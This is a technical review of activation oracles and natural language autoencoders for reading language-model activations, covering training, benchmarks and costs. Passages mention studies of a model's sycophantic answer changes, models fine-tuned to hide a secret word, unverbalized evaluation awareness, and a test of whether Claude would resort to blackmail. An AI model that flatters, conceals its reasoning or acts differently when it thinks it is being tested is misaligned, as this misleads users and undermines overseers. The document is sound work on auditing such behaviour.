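Anyone using an oracle on a safety problem will probably ask about things its training didn't cover. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) asked the public oracles for Qwen3 such questions and found that the answers were often too vague to be wrong. A language model judged about half of one set of 77 answers, on problems in mathematics, physics and logic, to be vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is unsure about a step in its calculation" doesn't help find out what went wrong, because it fits almost any difficult problem.

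When pushed to be specific, the oracles often gave confident but false answers. While the target was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, an oracle identified the right kind of problem but described arranging the letters in BANANA. Other errors were further off, such as an answer about hen houses when the puzzle was about ice cubes.

To rule out text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues included three tasks in which the nearby text would not help, and the oracles did no better than chance, or barely better, on all three:

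- **Predicting a number.** The target receives an arithmetic problem, and the oracle has to predict its answer before the target writes anything. It produced the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369.
- **Detecting flattery.** The target changes its answer to match a preference the user has expressed, then justifies the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish these justifications from ordinary ones.
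- **Finding a gap.** A puzzle lacks a piece of information that the target needs. The oracle never identified what was missing in 54 attempts.

Some of these failures are stronger evidence against the oracle than others. The target may not have computed the number yet, or may not have detected the gap, and then even a perfect decoder would have nothing to find. Flattery is a fairer test because the user's preference did change the target's answer. A linear probe did better than the oracle on the same activations, though the researchers scored the probe on its own training examples, which inflates its score.

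The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. When Jakkli and colleagues slightly steered the target towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected the change before it was noticeable in the target's text. On 15 multiple-choice questions about why the target was about to revise its reasoning, the oracle got 66% right, compared with 47% for a language model given only the corresponding text. Jakkli and colleagues found the released oracles disappointing as general-purpose safety tools but think the problems look fixable.

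### Better questions and AObench

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix some of these problems, and they blame much of the trouble on the LatentQA data. Many of its questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain. A decoder trained to answer them anyway learns to guess or give vague answers. The questions are also about instructions in a prompt, while users of an oracle mostly want to know about the target's own reasoning.

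Their replacement uses the target's own chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the target's activations on that part should plausibly contain the answer. Bauer and colleagues call these requirements targetedness and solvability. If the first part ends just before the target corrects an error, the question might be what it is about to correct. Unlike the pirate's goal, the answer comes from what the target did, as recorded in the second part. Sonnet's judgment that the activations contain the answer remains unverified.

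The team built AObench, a set of 11 tests, to measure the effect. Some tests, such as Taboo and flattery detection, come from earlier work. Others check whether an answer is specific, or whether it changes when the same tokens come from a different context. On a scale where 0 is chance, the original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised the score to 0.310, while replacing only the web text in the nearby-text task with text generated by the target model raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. Combining both changes with activations from five layers and a stronger injection raised the score to 0.435.

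The oracle also became more specific, rising from 0.076 to 0.205 on the same kind of scale. Hallucinations increased at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. After adjusting for this, they report that its score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They describe the capability gains as marginal but the gains in ease of use as substantial. The new training questions and several of the tests concern chains of thought, so part of the gain may come from training that more closely resembles the tests. The researchers also warn that the language models they use as judges are unreliable on open-ended answers. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

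### What the question gives away

The question "What is the secret word in this text?" implies that there is a secret word. If the target had no secret, the oracle would probably still name one, because nearly every question in training had an answer. The wording can also suggest a topic for the answer, which the oracle can elaborate on without using the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 on the LatentQA data and found that simply rewording a question moved scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. In one version of a question, they asked why the assistant had answered as it did, while in another they suggested a possible explanation by asking whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The oracles also produced made-up reasons. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle's explanation was that users choose "C4YOURSELF"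 because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the request. The researchers think their single, narrow dataset made both problems worse.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, measured the effect of wording with a trick question. The user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and Qwen3-8B has to recommend walking or driving. It usually recommends walking, although the car has to be there. Jo gave an oracle the activations from 16 replies, starting where the target began to state this recommendation, and changed only the question:

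| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The last question works best, but it contains both possible answers, so Jo asked the same question about activations from unrelated prompts on topics such as philosophy and recipes. The oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases, so that answer is weak evidence about the target. "Walk" is more informative, because the oracle gave that answer in only 4 of 23 cases for the unrelated prompts, compared with 15 of 22 replies just before the target stated its recommendation. The samples are small, but the check is easy to repeat with any question.

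For a yes-or-no question, the oracle's preference can be split into two parts:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes}\mid v,q)}{P(\text{no}\mid v,q)} = b(q) + s(v,q)$$

Here $b(q)$ is the average preference when the oracle gets question $q$ with unrelated activations, and $s(v,q)$ is what the activation $v$ adds. If $b(q)$ is −3, the oracle answers "no" unless the activation adds more than 3. It may then answer "no" every time, even if $s$ is consistently higher when "yes" is correct.

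Bauer and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen oracles. On a test of detecting flattery, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and a constant $b(q)$ doesn't affect it. Bauer and colleagues conclude that Jakkli and colleagues got poor results on this task largely because the oracle was biased towards "no". That can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also calculated an AUC and got only 0.60, although they used just 20 prompts.

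The order of the options can also affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, asking again with the options reversed, and averaging the two results. This cancels a bias toward the last option.

Such corrections work when the possible answers are known in advance, but they are much harder to apply to open questions and don't help a user who doesn't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. A decoder that received no question produced text indicating that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user this way, a "yes" could have been a guess based on the question.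 They therefore give more weight to unprompted text, which is what natural language autoencoders produce.

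## Natural language autoencoders

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a decoder writes a description of one activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The decoder gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. This main stage of training therefore does not need answers that researchers know in advance, unlike the training of an activation oracle.

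Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. They note that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023 under the name Consistency Lens.

### From an activation to text and back

For the sentence "The river that flows through Vienna is the", one round trip works as follows.

1. The target model processes the sentence, and the researchers save the activation $h$ at the final "the" after layer $\ell$. They rescale it to length 1. In the main experiments on Claude models, $\ell$ lies two-thirds of the way through the model.
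2. The decoder $D$, which has the same architecture as the target, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one token's embedding. The decoder writes an explanation $z$, perhaps "A geography sentence about Austria; the name of a river comes next".
3. The reconstructor $R$ receives this explanation inside a short prompt. It is a copy of the target that keeps only the first $\ell$ layers.
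4. A learned affine map turns the reconstructor's state at its last token into an estimate of $h$.

The cut in step 3 makes the reconstructor stop at the layer whose activation it has to match, and also makes it smaller. *NLA Models*, kitft's collection of released models, lists the decoder for Gemma 3 27B at 27 billion parameters and its reconstructor at 19 billion. The map in step 4 is necessary because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the reconstructor's own state comes from processing a prompt with a description in it. The target had processed a sentence about Vienna.

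The reconstructor receives neither the original sentence nor the activation, so all its information about $h$ has to come through the text. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

A raw distance is hard to interpret, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with that of a lazy guesser who always answers with the mean activation $\bar h$:

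$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, with two numbers each instead of thousands: (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.5. The reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.6, 0.8) for the second. The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, which average 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.50 = 0.52.

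The second reconstruction in this example is hardly better than the mean, but the average doesn't show that. FVE also weights each direction in the activation by how much it varies. If a fact about the user accounts for a tiny part of the vector, leaving it out of the explanation barely lowers FVE.

### Why the decoder needs reinforcement learning

The reconstructor takes a finished text as input and its correct output is a known vector, so training it is ordinary regression. A small change in its weights changes its estimate of that vector slightly, so calculus gives which direction to adjust each weight.

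The decoder's weights affect the loss only through the choice of words. A small change in them can't turn "Austria" into something slightly more like "Vienna"; it can only make one word a little more probable and another a little less. The error signal therefore has no smooth path back through the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the negative error as a reward instead:

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

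For the open models, they maximise this reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The decoder writes several explanations of the same activation, and training compares them. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.20, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40, GRPO makes the first two more probable because their errors are below the average of 0.30, and makes the last two less probable. The first and last get the strongest push because they are furthest from the average.

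The reward applies to the whole explanation, so training also makes a wrong detail in a good explanation more probable, at least until further comparisons separate it from the useful parts. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method, discusses a remedy in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* that relies on the reconstructor being differentiable, which means it could in principle be used to measure how much each word contributed. Chalnev tried one smooth approximation that would let the error train the decoder directly, but had not got it to work.

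Both models learn from the same batch of explanations. The reconstructor adapts to what the decoder writes, and the decoder learns to write what the reconstructor can use. The loss doesn't require the words in the explanations to have their ordinary English meaning.

### A starting style written by Claude

Two measures keep the text in readable English. The first is a warm start, which is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut snippets of text at random points and saved the activation at each cut. For each cut snippet, Claude Opus 4.5 listed the four or five features that a language model would find most useful for predicting what comes next. The decoder learned to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list.

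One snippet, about Korean history, breaks off at "in the Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude describes a formal historical chronicle, expects an account of a cabinet meeting and notes that "Jos" has to be completed as "Joseon".

After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though their FVE rose.

The second measure is a penalty during reinforcement learning. Šekrst and Geld describe it as a comparison between the decoder's current probabilities for the next token and those it had after the warm start. In its usual form, the decoder maximises

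$$r(h,z) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(D(\cdot \mid h)\,\Vert\, D_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

where $D_0$ is the decoder as the warm start left it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. If the decoder began to write a string of odd symbols that the reconstructor happened to understand, the penalty would be large, because $D_0$ would almost never have written that string. But the penalty applies to style and not to truth. A fluent false sentence costs no more than a fluent true one if $D_0$ was equally likely to write both.

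From there, each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount to the FVE. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated ended up between 0.6 and 0.8. The released Qwen2.5-7B version scores 0.752 on its training data, according to kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An outside user, ceselder, reproduced the method on a newer model and reports in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* that the FVE started at 53% in reinforcement learning and levelled off at about 78% after 800 steps.

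### What the warm start builds in

Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about the target model, and the decoder first learns to write such guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary web text for this stage because it contains no assistant whose thoughts Claude might speculate about, though they did not study the effect carefully.

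Some of the traits the decoder inherits from the summaries are easy to spot. The Claude NLAs still write short paragraphs with bold headings. The released open versions write three paragraphs. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that the first two describe the wider context and the last describes the token itself. The explanations mostly cover genre, format and the likely continuation because the summaries were meant to list whatever helps to predict the next words.

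*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much of the content comes from the warm start. The project retrained the Qwen2.5-7B version several times, changing only Claude's summaries. In one run, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The decoder learned to add it to every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 iterations, 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city. Explanations are limited to 150 tokens, so words unrelated to the activation take up space that could be used to describe it.

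In a third run, Claude had to make false statements about each text. The table compares this run with a normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in each explanation, and "true" means true of the text the target processed.

| Starting summaries | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

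Reinforcement learning removes irrelevant content, but it doesn't replace falsehoods that are systematically related to the text. If the decoder always describes exercise guides as books about exercise, the reconstructor can learn that this description means an exercise guide. Claude also kept quoting the correct last word even when it had to lie about everything else. Those quotes may matter a great deal, because an NLA whose summaries consisted of the last paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

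These runs used one small model and a fifth of the documents in the original recipe, and even the normal version produced far fewer true claims than Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. The false summaries were also an extreme case. Still, the small difference in FVE shows that a developer could hardly tell from the score if the decoder had learned something wrong during the warm start.

### What further training adds

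Researchers can't list everything an activation encodes, but they can choose texts for which they know one thing it should encode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests this way. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one in which the target model processes about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The marked options are either all correct or all incorrect, and a good explanation should state which.

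Scores on these tests improved over training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small. On the classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose only from 83% to 86%, so most of that ability was present early in training. The remaining errors may occur because the chosen activation lacks the information, the test is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ too much for a clean comparison, but this result is a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE.

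A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can show that an NLA improves during training, but not that it offers anything the text doesn't.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the training teaches a general skill. They fine-tuned the Opus 4.6 decoder from four stages of its training on the LatentQA data, turning each version into an activation oracle. All four beat an oracle fine-tuned from a copy of Opus without the decoder training. But more reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and the version with only the warm start sometimes did best. Preparing the decoder with the nearby-text task from activation oracles was often about as good and took less compute.

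The prose gets steadily worse as training continues, which is unsurprising because the reward doesn't measure its quality. Explanations from late in training are full of alternatives and invented quotations. For the line break in a rhyme about a carrot, the Opus 4.6 decoder produced several versions of a verse that isn't in the text, most of them ending in "rabbit".

Part of this decline may be avoidable. The recipe applies a logarithm to the reward because, in early trials, a few unusually long activations produced huge errors. Rescaling every activation to the same length has since solved that problem. When the team dropped the logarithm in informal trials, training was slower and one set of scores fell slightly, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

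False claims remained frequent throughout, at a roughly constant rate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that confabulation instead rose as reconstruction improved on three open models.

### Chalnev's version

Chalnev's system for Qwen3-8B also has a decoder and a reconstructor, and its training begins with a supervised stage, followed by GRPO with a KL penalty. The supervised stage uses about 50,000 examples of the kind used to train activation oracles (LatentQA questions and the prediction of nearby tokens) instead of Claude's summaries.

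The resulting descriptions mostly guess at the surrounding text. In a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the decoder described the activation at "She" as Sarah giving away marbles, which has the right structure but the wrong details. Chalnev suspects that reinforcement learning entrenches whatever habit the decoder starts with, whether describing or guessing the text. The experiments with false summaries fit this explanation.

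The rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 to the originals. For vectors of length 1, the squared error follows directly from the cosine:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(h, \hat h))$$

For unit vectors, a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.4. Their variance is at most 1, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be at most 0.6, and lower if the activations are similar to one another.

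Even so, the descriptions were specific enough to tell activations apart. Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions, and 95.7% of the rebuilt activations were closer to their own original than to any other. A description can therefore identify an activation without describing it accurately, as Šekrst and Geld argue.

Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes on the same activations. GPT-5 read each description and answered a yes-or-no question about the text.

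| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the news item about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the verb in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Which language is it? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The failure on languages came from training on English text alone. A version trained on several languages reached 78.5%. Arithmetic is a more serious problem. Given the activation at the end of a problem with a two-digit answer, the decoder never produced the right number. Its description contained the correct first digit only 52% of the time, while a linear probe found that digit every time.

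Activation oracles had failed a similar test, but the target model might not yet have computed the answer in that case. Here the probe shows that the vector contained at least the first digit. Either the decoder had not learned to find it, or training had not rewarded the decoder for mentioning it. Chalnev recommends training a probe when the researcher knows in advance what to look for.

### Four changes to the recipe

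Bazzani and Mossing, who also worked on the original method, tried to give the decoder more information and make its claims more accurate. Their baseline is a standard NLA for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, trained with 500 iterations of reinforcement learning.

**More layers.** Some information is easier to find before layer 24. In the secret-word game Taboo, the baseline decoder named certain words, such as "snow" and "ship", more reliably from an early-layer activation, although its training had covered only layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing therefore filled 28 slots in the decoder's prompt with the activations at the same token after layers 8 to 35:

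$$\big(h_8(t),\, h_9(t),\, \dots,\, h_{35}(t)\big)$$

The reconstructor still rebuilds only $h_{24}(t)$, because rebuilding other layers as well brought no clear benefit. The new decoder recovered those early-layer secret words more often. It was also better at naming a concept that the researchers had added at layer 12, as expected for a decoder that receives that layer. On the other tests, it did about as well as the baseline or better.

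The decoder receives 28 layers, but its reward depends only on how well layer 24 can be rebuilt from its text. Bazzani and Mossing point out that the decoder may leave out useful information from another layer if mentioning it doesn't help rebuild layer 24.

**Earlier positions.** A 29th slot holds a weighted average of what came before the current token. For each earlier position $s$, the weight depends on how well a transformed version of its activation matches the current one:

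$$p(t) = \sum_{s<t} w_s\, W_V h_{24}(s), \qquad w_s \propto \exp\!\big(\tau\, \hat q \cdot \hat k_s\big)$$

Here $\hat q$ is the current activation and $\hat k_s$ is $W_K h_{24}(s)$, both scaled to length 1. Training sets the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ and the number $\tau$, which controls how much weight the average gives to the best matches. Using this average helped the decoder identify when a book was written but made little difference elsewhere.

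A more direct alternative gave the decoder the activations from 12 consecutive positions. It brought a similar gain, but the decoder began to copy the original text. Its explanations contained runs of 11.2 consecutive tokens from that text on average, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. Copying helps reconstruction, because a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64.

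**Spans instead of single tokens.** Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript is too expensive, so Bazzani and Mossing also tried decoding the average of $w$ neighbouring activations. If $u_\ell(t)$ stands for the activation at position $t$, rescaled to length 1, the average is

$$\frac{u_\ell(t) + u_\ell(t-1) + \dots + u_\ell(t-w+1)}{w}$$

Averaging loses less information when that information is spread over more positions. The secret word in Taboo shows up mainly at the start of the assistant's reply, so wider windows dilute it. When the target invents a fact, signs of this appear throughout the invented passage, and a wider window makes them easier to detect until it extends beyond the passage. The researchers trained a decoder on a mixture of single activations and averages over 4 to 256 positions. With wide windows, it recovered secret words and injected concepts better than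 the multilayer NLA. On single activations, it did about as well on most tests and better at Taboo, for unknown reasons.

**Checking the claims.** The last change adds a second reward. For 50 iterations after the normal training, Claude Opus 4.8 gave each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the decoder maximised

$$r(h,z) + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

This $\beta$ is a new constant, set so that the accuracy score accounts for about half of the variation in the reward. The judge received the text before the activation, along with four continuations that the target might have written, so it could check claims about the text so far and about what comes next.

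The share of true claims about the text rose substantially. The decoder became somewhat less sensitive to injected concepts, but the other tests showed no meaningful decline. The phase had to be short, because rewarding accuracy throughout training made the explanations vague and hedged. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the baseline named the wrong universities, while the supervised version mentioned only an "academic event or presentation announcement" with some link to language or culture.

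The judge had instructions to ignore claims it could not check, including those about the target's inner state. The new reward therefore directly affects only claims about the text, which a user who has the text can check anyway. A decoder that invents fewer quotations may also make up less about the target's inner state, but the accuracy test doesn't measure that.

The combined version uses all the changes except the averaged spans and beats the baseline on most tests. It doesn't do better at inferring a blogger's age or at detecting whether a misleading hint changed the target's answer. Every score rose in the first 100 iterations of training, but some then levelled off or fell even though reconstruction kept improving.

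*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* traces one weakness to the squared-error loss. Under this loss, the best reconstruction is the average of all activations that fit the text. Suppose a vague explanation fits four activations and a more precise one fits only two of them, but both groups have the same average. The reconstructor returns the same vector either way, so the decoder gets no reward for the extra precision. The paper proposes a variant, Flow-NLA, that does more than reconstruct a single point.

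### Describing the difference between two models

Developers often want to know what fine-tuning changed in a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an NLA can describe the change directly. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt $x$, subtract one activation from the other at the same position $p$, and give the decoder the result:

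$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\, \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}) - h_p(x;\, \theta_{\text{original}})$$

The decoder learned to describe whole activations, so it may not be able to interpret the difference between two activations. It also receives every vector at the same length, so its text can indicate the direction of a change but not its size.

The team used word analogies to test whether arithmetic on activations carries over to the text. For "Vienna is to Austria as Lisbon is to Portugal", they would add the activations for "Austria" and "Lisbon", subtract the one for "Vienna", and look for "Portugal" in the description. Across four released NLAs, when the activations came from the words themselves, 80–87% of descriptions named the target word and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The target word still appeared in 77–82% of descriptions when the team kept only analogies in which the third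 word alone, here "Lisbon", never led the decoder to the target.

An NLA also has to work on the fine-tuned model. Earlier reports of good transfer mostly held up for light fine-tuning. On 20 Taboo versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the original NLA's FVE rose by 0.08 to 0.12. But for Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked for the secret word. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which had heavy further training on code, the NLA was unusable.

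The differences revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models, even though the prompts never mentioned it. The word appeared most reliably at tokens before the user's message, such as those of the system prompt. Activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor doesn't need a clever prompt and the fine-tuned model doesn't have to generate anything. But the auditor needs other fine-tuned models for comparison, because "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" also appeared in the descriptions of many models that had a different secret word.

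A harder test resembled the harmful-advice audit of activation oracles. An AI agent used each method's output to work out what topic each of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B had been fine-tuned on, and its reports were graded from 1 to 5. The Activation Difference Lens applies Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering to the same differences. The prompting agent could not see activations but could send five prompts to both models.

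| Fine-tuning topic | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA did better than prompting alone but worse on average than both other methods. Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how its descriptions begin. One opened with "Blog-style article tone" and only then mentioned financial advice. Similar labels appeared in nearly every description, so the agent mistook them for the main finding. This style comes from the warm start and suits next-word prediction, but it makes auditing harder.

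The team then continued the reinforcement learning on differences, with a bonus whenever a description contained the right word. The training data came from word analogies and six Taboo models. On seven other Taboo models, descriptions from the Qwen2.5-7B decoder contained the secret word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

The bonus requires known answers, which NLAs were designed to avoid needing. As the bonus made the secret words more frequent in the Qwen decoder's text, words such as "hint" and "secret", which indicate that the model is hiding something, became rarer.

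## What the extra models cost

A decoder takes up memory, needs training, uses computing time whenever it describes an activation, and may stop working when the target model changes. The table compares the main designs on these points. It also includes a linear probe and a decoder that developers discard after training, as SIM-CoT allows. An H100-hour is one hour on a single H100, an Nvidia processor for AI.

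| Tool | Extra parameters | Training | Reading | When the target changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heima's decoders | One 8B model with three adapters | One fine-tuning run per reasoning stage | About 168 tokens per explained answer on MMStar | Three decoders to check or retrain |
| Activation oracle | An adapter, about 2% of an 8B target | 10 H100-hours for an 8B target | A short answer per question, for one or many activations | Reusable on light fine-tunes |
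| NLA | A copy of the target, plus about two-thirds of another for training | 576 H100-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27B target | About 500 tokens per activation | Reusable on most light fine-tunes, with losses on the largest model |
| Decoder dropped after training | None in use | A second model trained alongside the target | None | Trained again with the target |
| Linear probe | A few thousand | A quick fit on labelled examples | One multiplication per number in the activation | Labelled examples needed to check or refit it |

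### Memory

Heima needs a separately trained decoder for each reasoning stage. Three complete decoders would have 24 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the 11-billion-parameter target model. But Shen and colleagues trained the decoders with LoRA, so all three can share one frozen copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Based on that model's dimensions, each rank-16 adapter has about 44 million parameters, so the base and three adapters together have about 8.2 billion. A fourth stage would add less than 1% to that total but would need its own training run.

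The decoders don't have to be in memory while Heima answers questions. A developer could save the three hidden states from each answer and load the decoders only when someone wants an explanation. Each state has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so the states for a million answers would take up about 25 gigabytes.

An activation oracle can share its base weights with the target model, since switching on an adapter turns the target into the oracle. For Qwen3-8B, the rank-64 adapter that Karvonen and colleagues used has about 175 million parameters. If the target is a fully fine-tuned variant, the original model has to be in memory too, because the adapter was trained for the original weights.

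NLAs are much larger. For Llama 3.3 70B, kitft lists a decoder with 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 47 billion. Reading hidden states requires only the decoder, but at 16 bits per parameter it takes up about 142 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. Additional checkpoints can be smaller. For Qwen3.6-27B, ceselder released the reinforcement-learning checkpoints as files that attach to a shared base model.

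### Training

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about 65 million tokens. The oracle for Qwen3-8B needed 10 H100-hours and the one for Gemma-2-9B-IT needed 12. The largest, for Llama 3.3 70B, took 90 processor-hours on H200s, which have more memory than H100s. Each run took about 1.3 GPU-hours per billion parameters.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for Gemma 3 27B for 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each, raising its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. This took 576 H100-hours, or about 21 per billion parameters, roughly 16 times the rate for oracles. These figures exclude the supervised warm start for both models.

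Much of the difference comes from the text the decoder has to write during reinforcement learning. Bazzani and Mossing's baseline runs for 500 iterations, each with eight explanations for each of 256 activations, which makes about a million explanations of up to 150 tokens. The decoder generates this text one token at a time, whereas an oracle learns from finished answers that it can process in parallel.

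Using other models adds to the cost. Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 500,000 starting summaries, one for each of five positions in each of 100,000 documents. In a short phase of checking claims, they also used Claude Opus 4.8 to make 12,800 judgments, each covering a group of eight explanations.

### When explanations cancel Heima's saving

On the benchmark MMStar, LLaVA-CoT generates an average of 181 tokens per answer and Heima about 13. Decoding all three stages brings back roughly the 168 tokens that Heima saved. If users ask for explanations of a share $p$ of the answers, the average is

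$$\text{tokens per answer} \approx 13 + 168p$$

If one answer in ten is explained, this comes to 30 tokens, a saving of 84%. If half are explained, it comes to 97 tokens, and the saving disappears only when $p$ reaches 1.

The formula assumes that the decoded stages are as long as the ones LLaVA-CoT writes. It also treats a token from an 8B decoder as equal to one from the 11B target, and ignores the prompts that the decoders process. These last two simplifications pull in opposite directions. Suppose that the cost of a token is proportional to the size of the model, and that each of the three decoder prompts has 60 tokens, including the question. In units of one token times one billion parameters, the costs are:

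- LLaVA-CoT's written answer: 181 × 11 = 1,991
- Heima's answer: 13 × 11 = 143
- Decoding: (168 + 180) × 8 = 2,784

The two approaches then use the same number of tokens when $143 + 2{,}784p = 1{,}991$, so $p$ is about 0.66. Explaining every answer would therefore use more tokens than writing out the reasoning. But prompt tokens take little time, because a model processes them in parallel. Heima also still gives the user an answer sooner, since the decoding can happen later.

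### Reading a long transcript

An NLA produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so running one over every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. Bazzani and Mossing's cap of 150 tokens per explanation would reduce the output for 10,000 tokens of transcript to 1.5 million.

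Averaging the activations over spans, as Bazzani and Mossing do, saves much more. The table applies the widths they used in training to a 10,000-token transcript, with 500 tokens per explanation:

| Activations per span | Explanations | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 1,250,000 |
| 16 | 625 | 312,500 |
| 64 | 157 | about 80,000 |
| 256 | 40 | 20,000 |

When activations are averaged over a span, the text no longer shows where in the span something occurred, and brief signals fade. Suppose that only one of 64 activations holds a secret word. Averaging divides that part of the vector by 64. If the activations otherwise have little in common, they partly cancel out, and the average is only about an eighth as long as each of them. Rescaling it to full length then brings the signal back to about an eighth of its original strength. The more the activations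 have in common, the less rescaling restores, and the signal can stay as low as a sixty-fourth. A signal present at all 64 positions doesn't fade. This is why wide spans hid the secret words in Taboo but helped to reveal invented facts.

Pooling also makes claims harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens, but pooling produces only one explanation for the whole span.

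Another way to save is to read only some of the tokens. To look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens per transcript, at a cost of about 25,000 output tokens. If a fraction $f$ of the tokens would reveal the signal, the chance that $n$ independent random picks all miss it is

$$(1-f)^n$$

With 50 random picks, the chance of missing every relevant token is about 8% when $f$, the share of tokens that are relevant, is 5%, but 61% when $f$ is 1%. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA's explanations mentioned a test in fewer transcripts than Claude's own written remarks did. The researchers attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. Sampling can't fully account for the gap, because explanations of tokens right next to those remarks didn't mention a test either.

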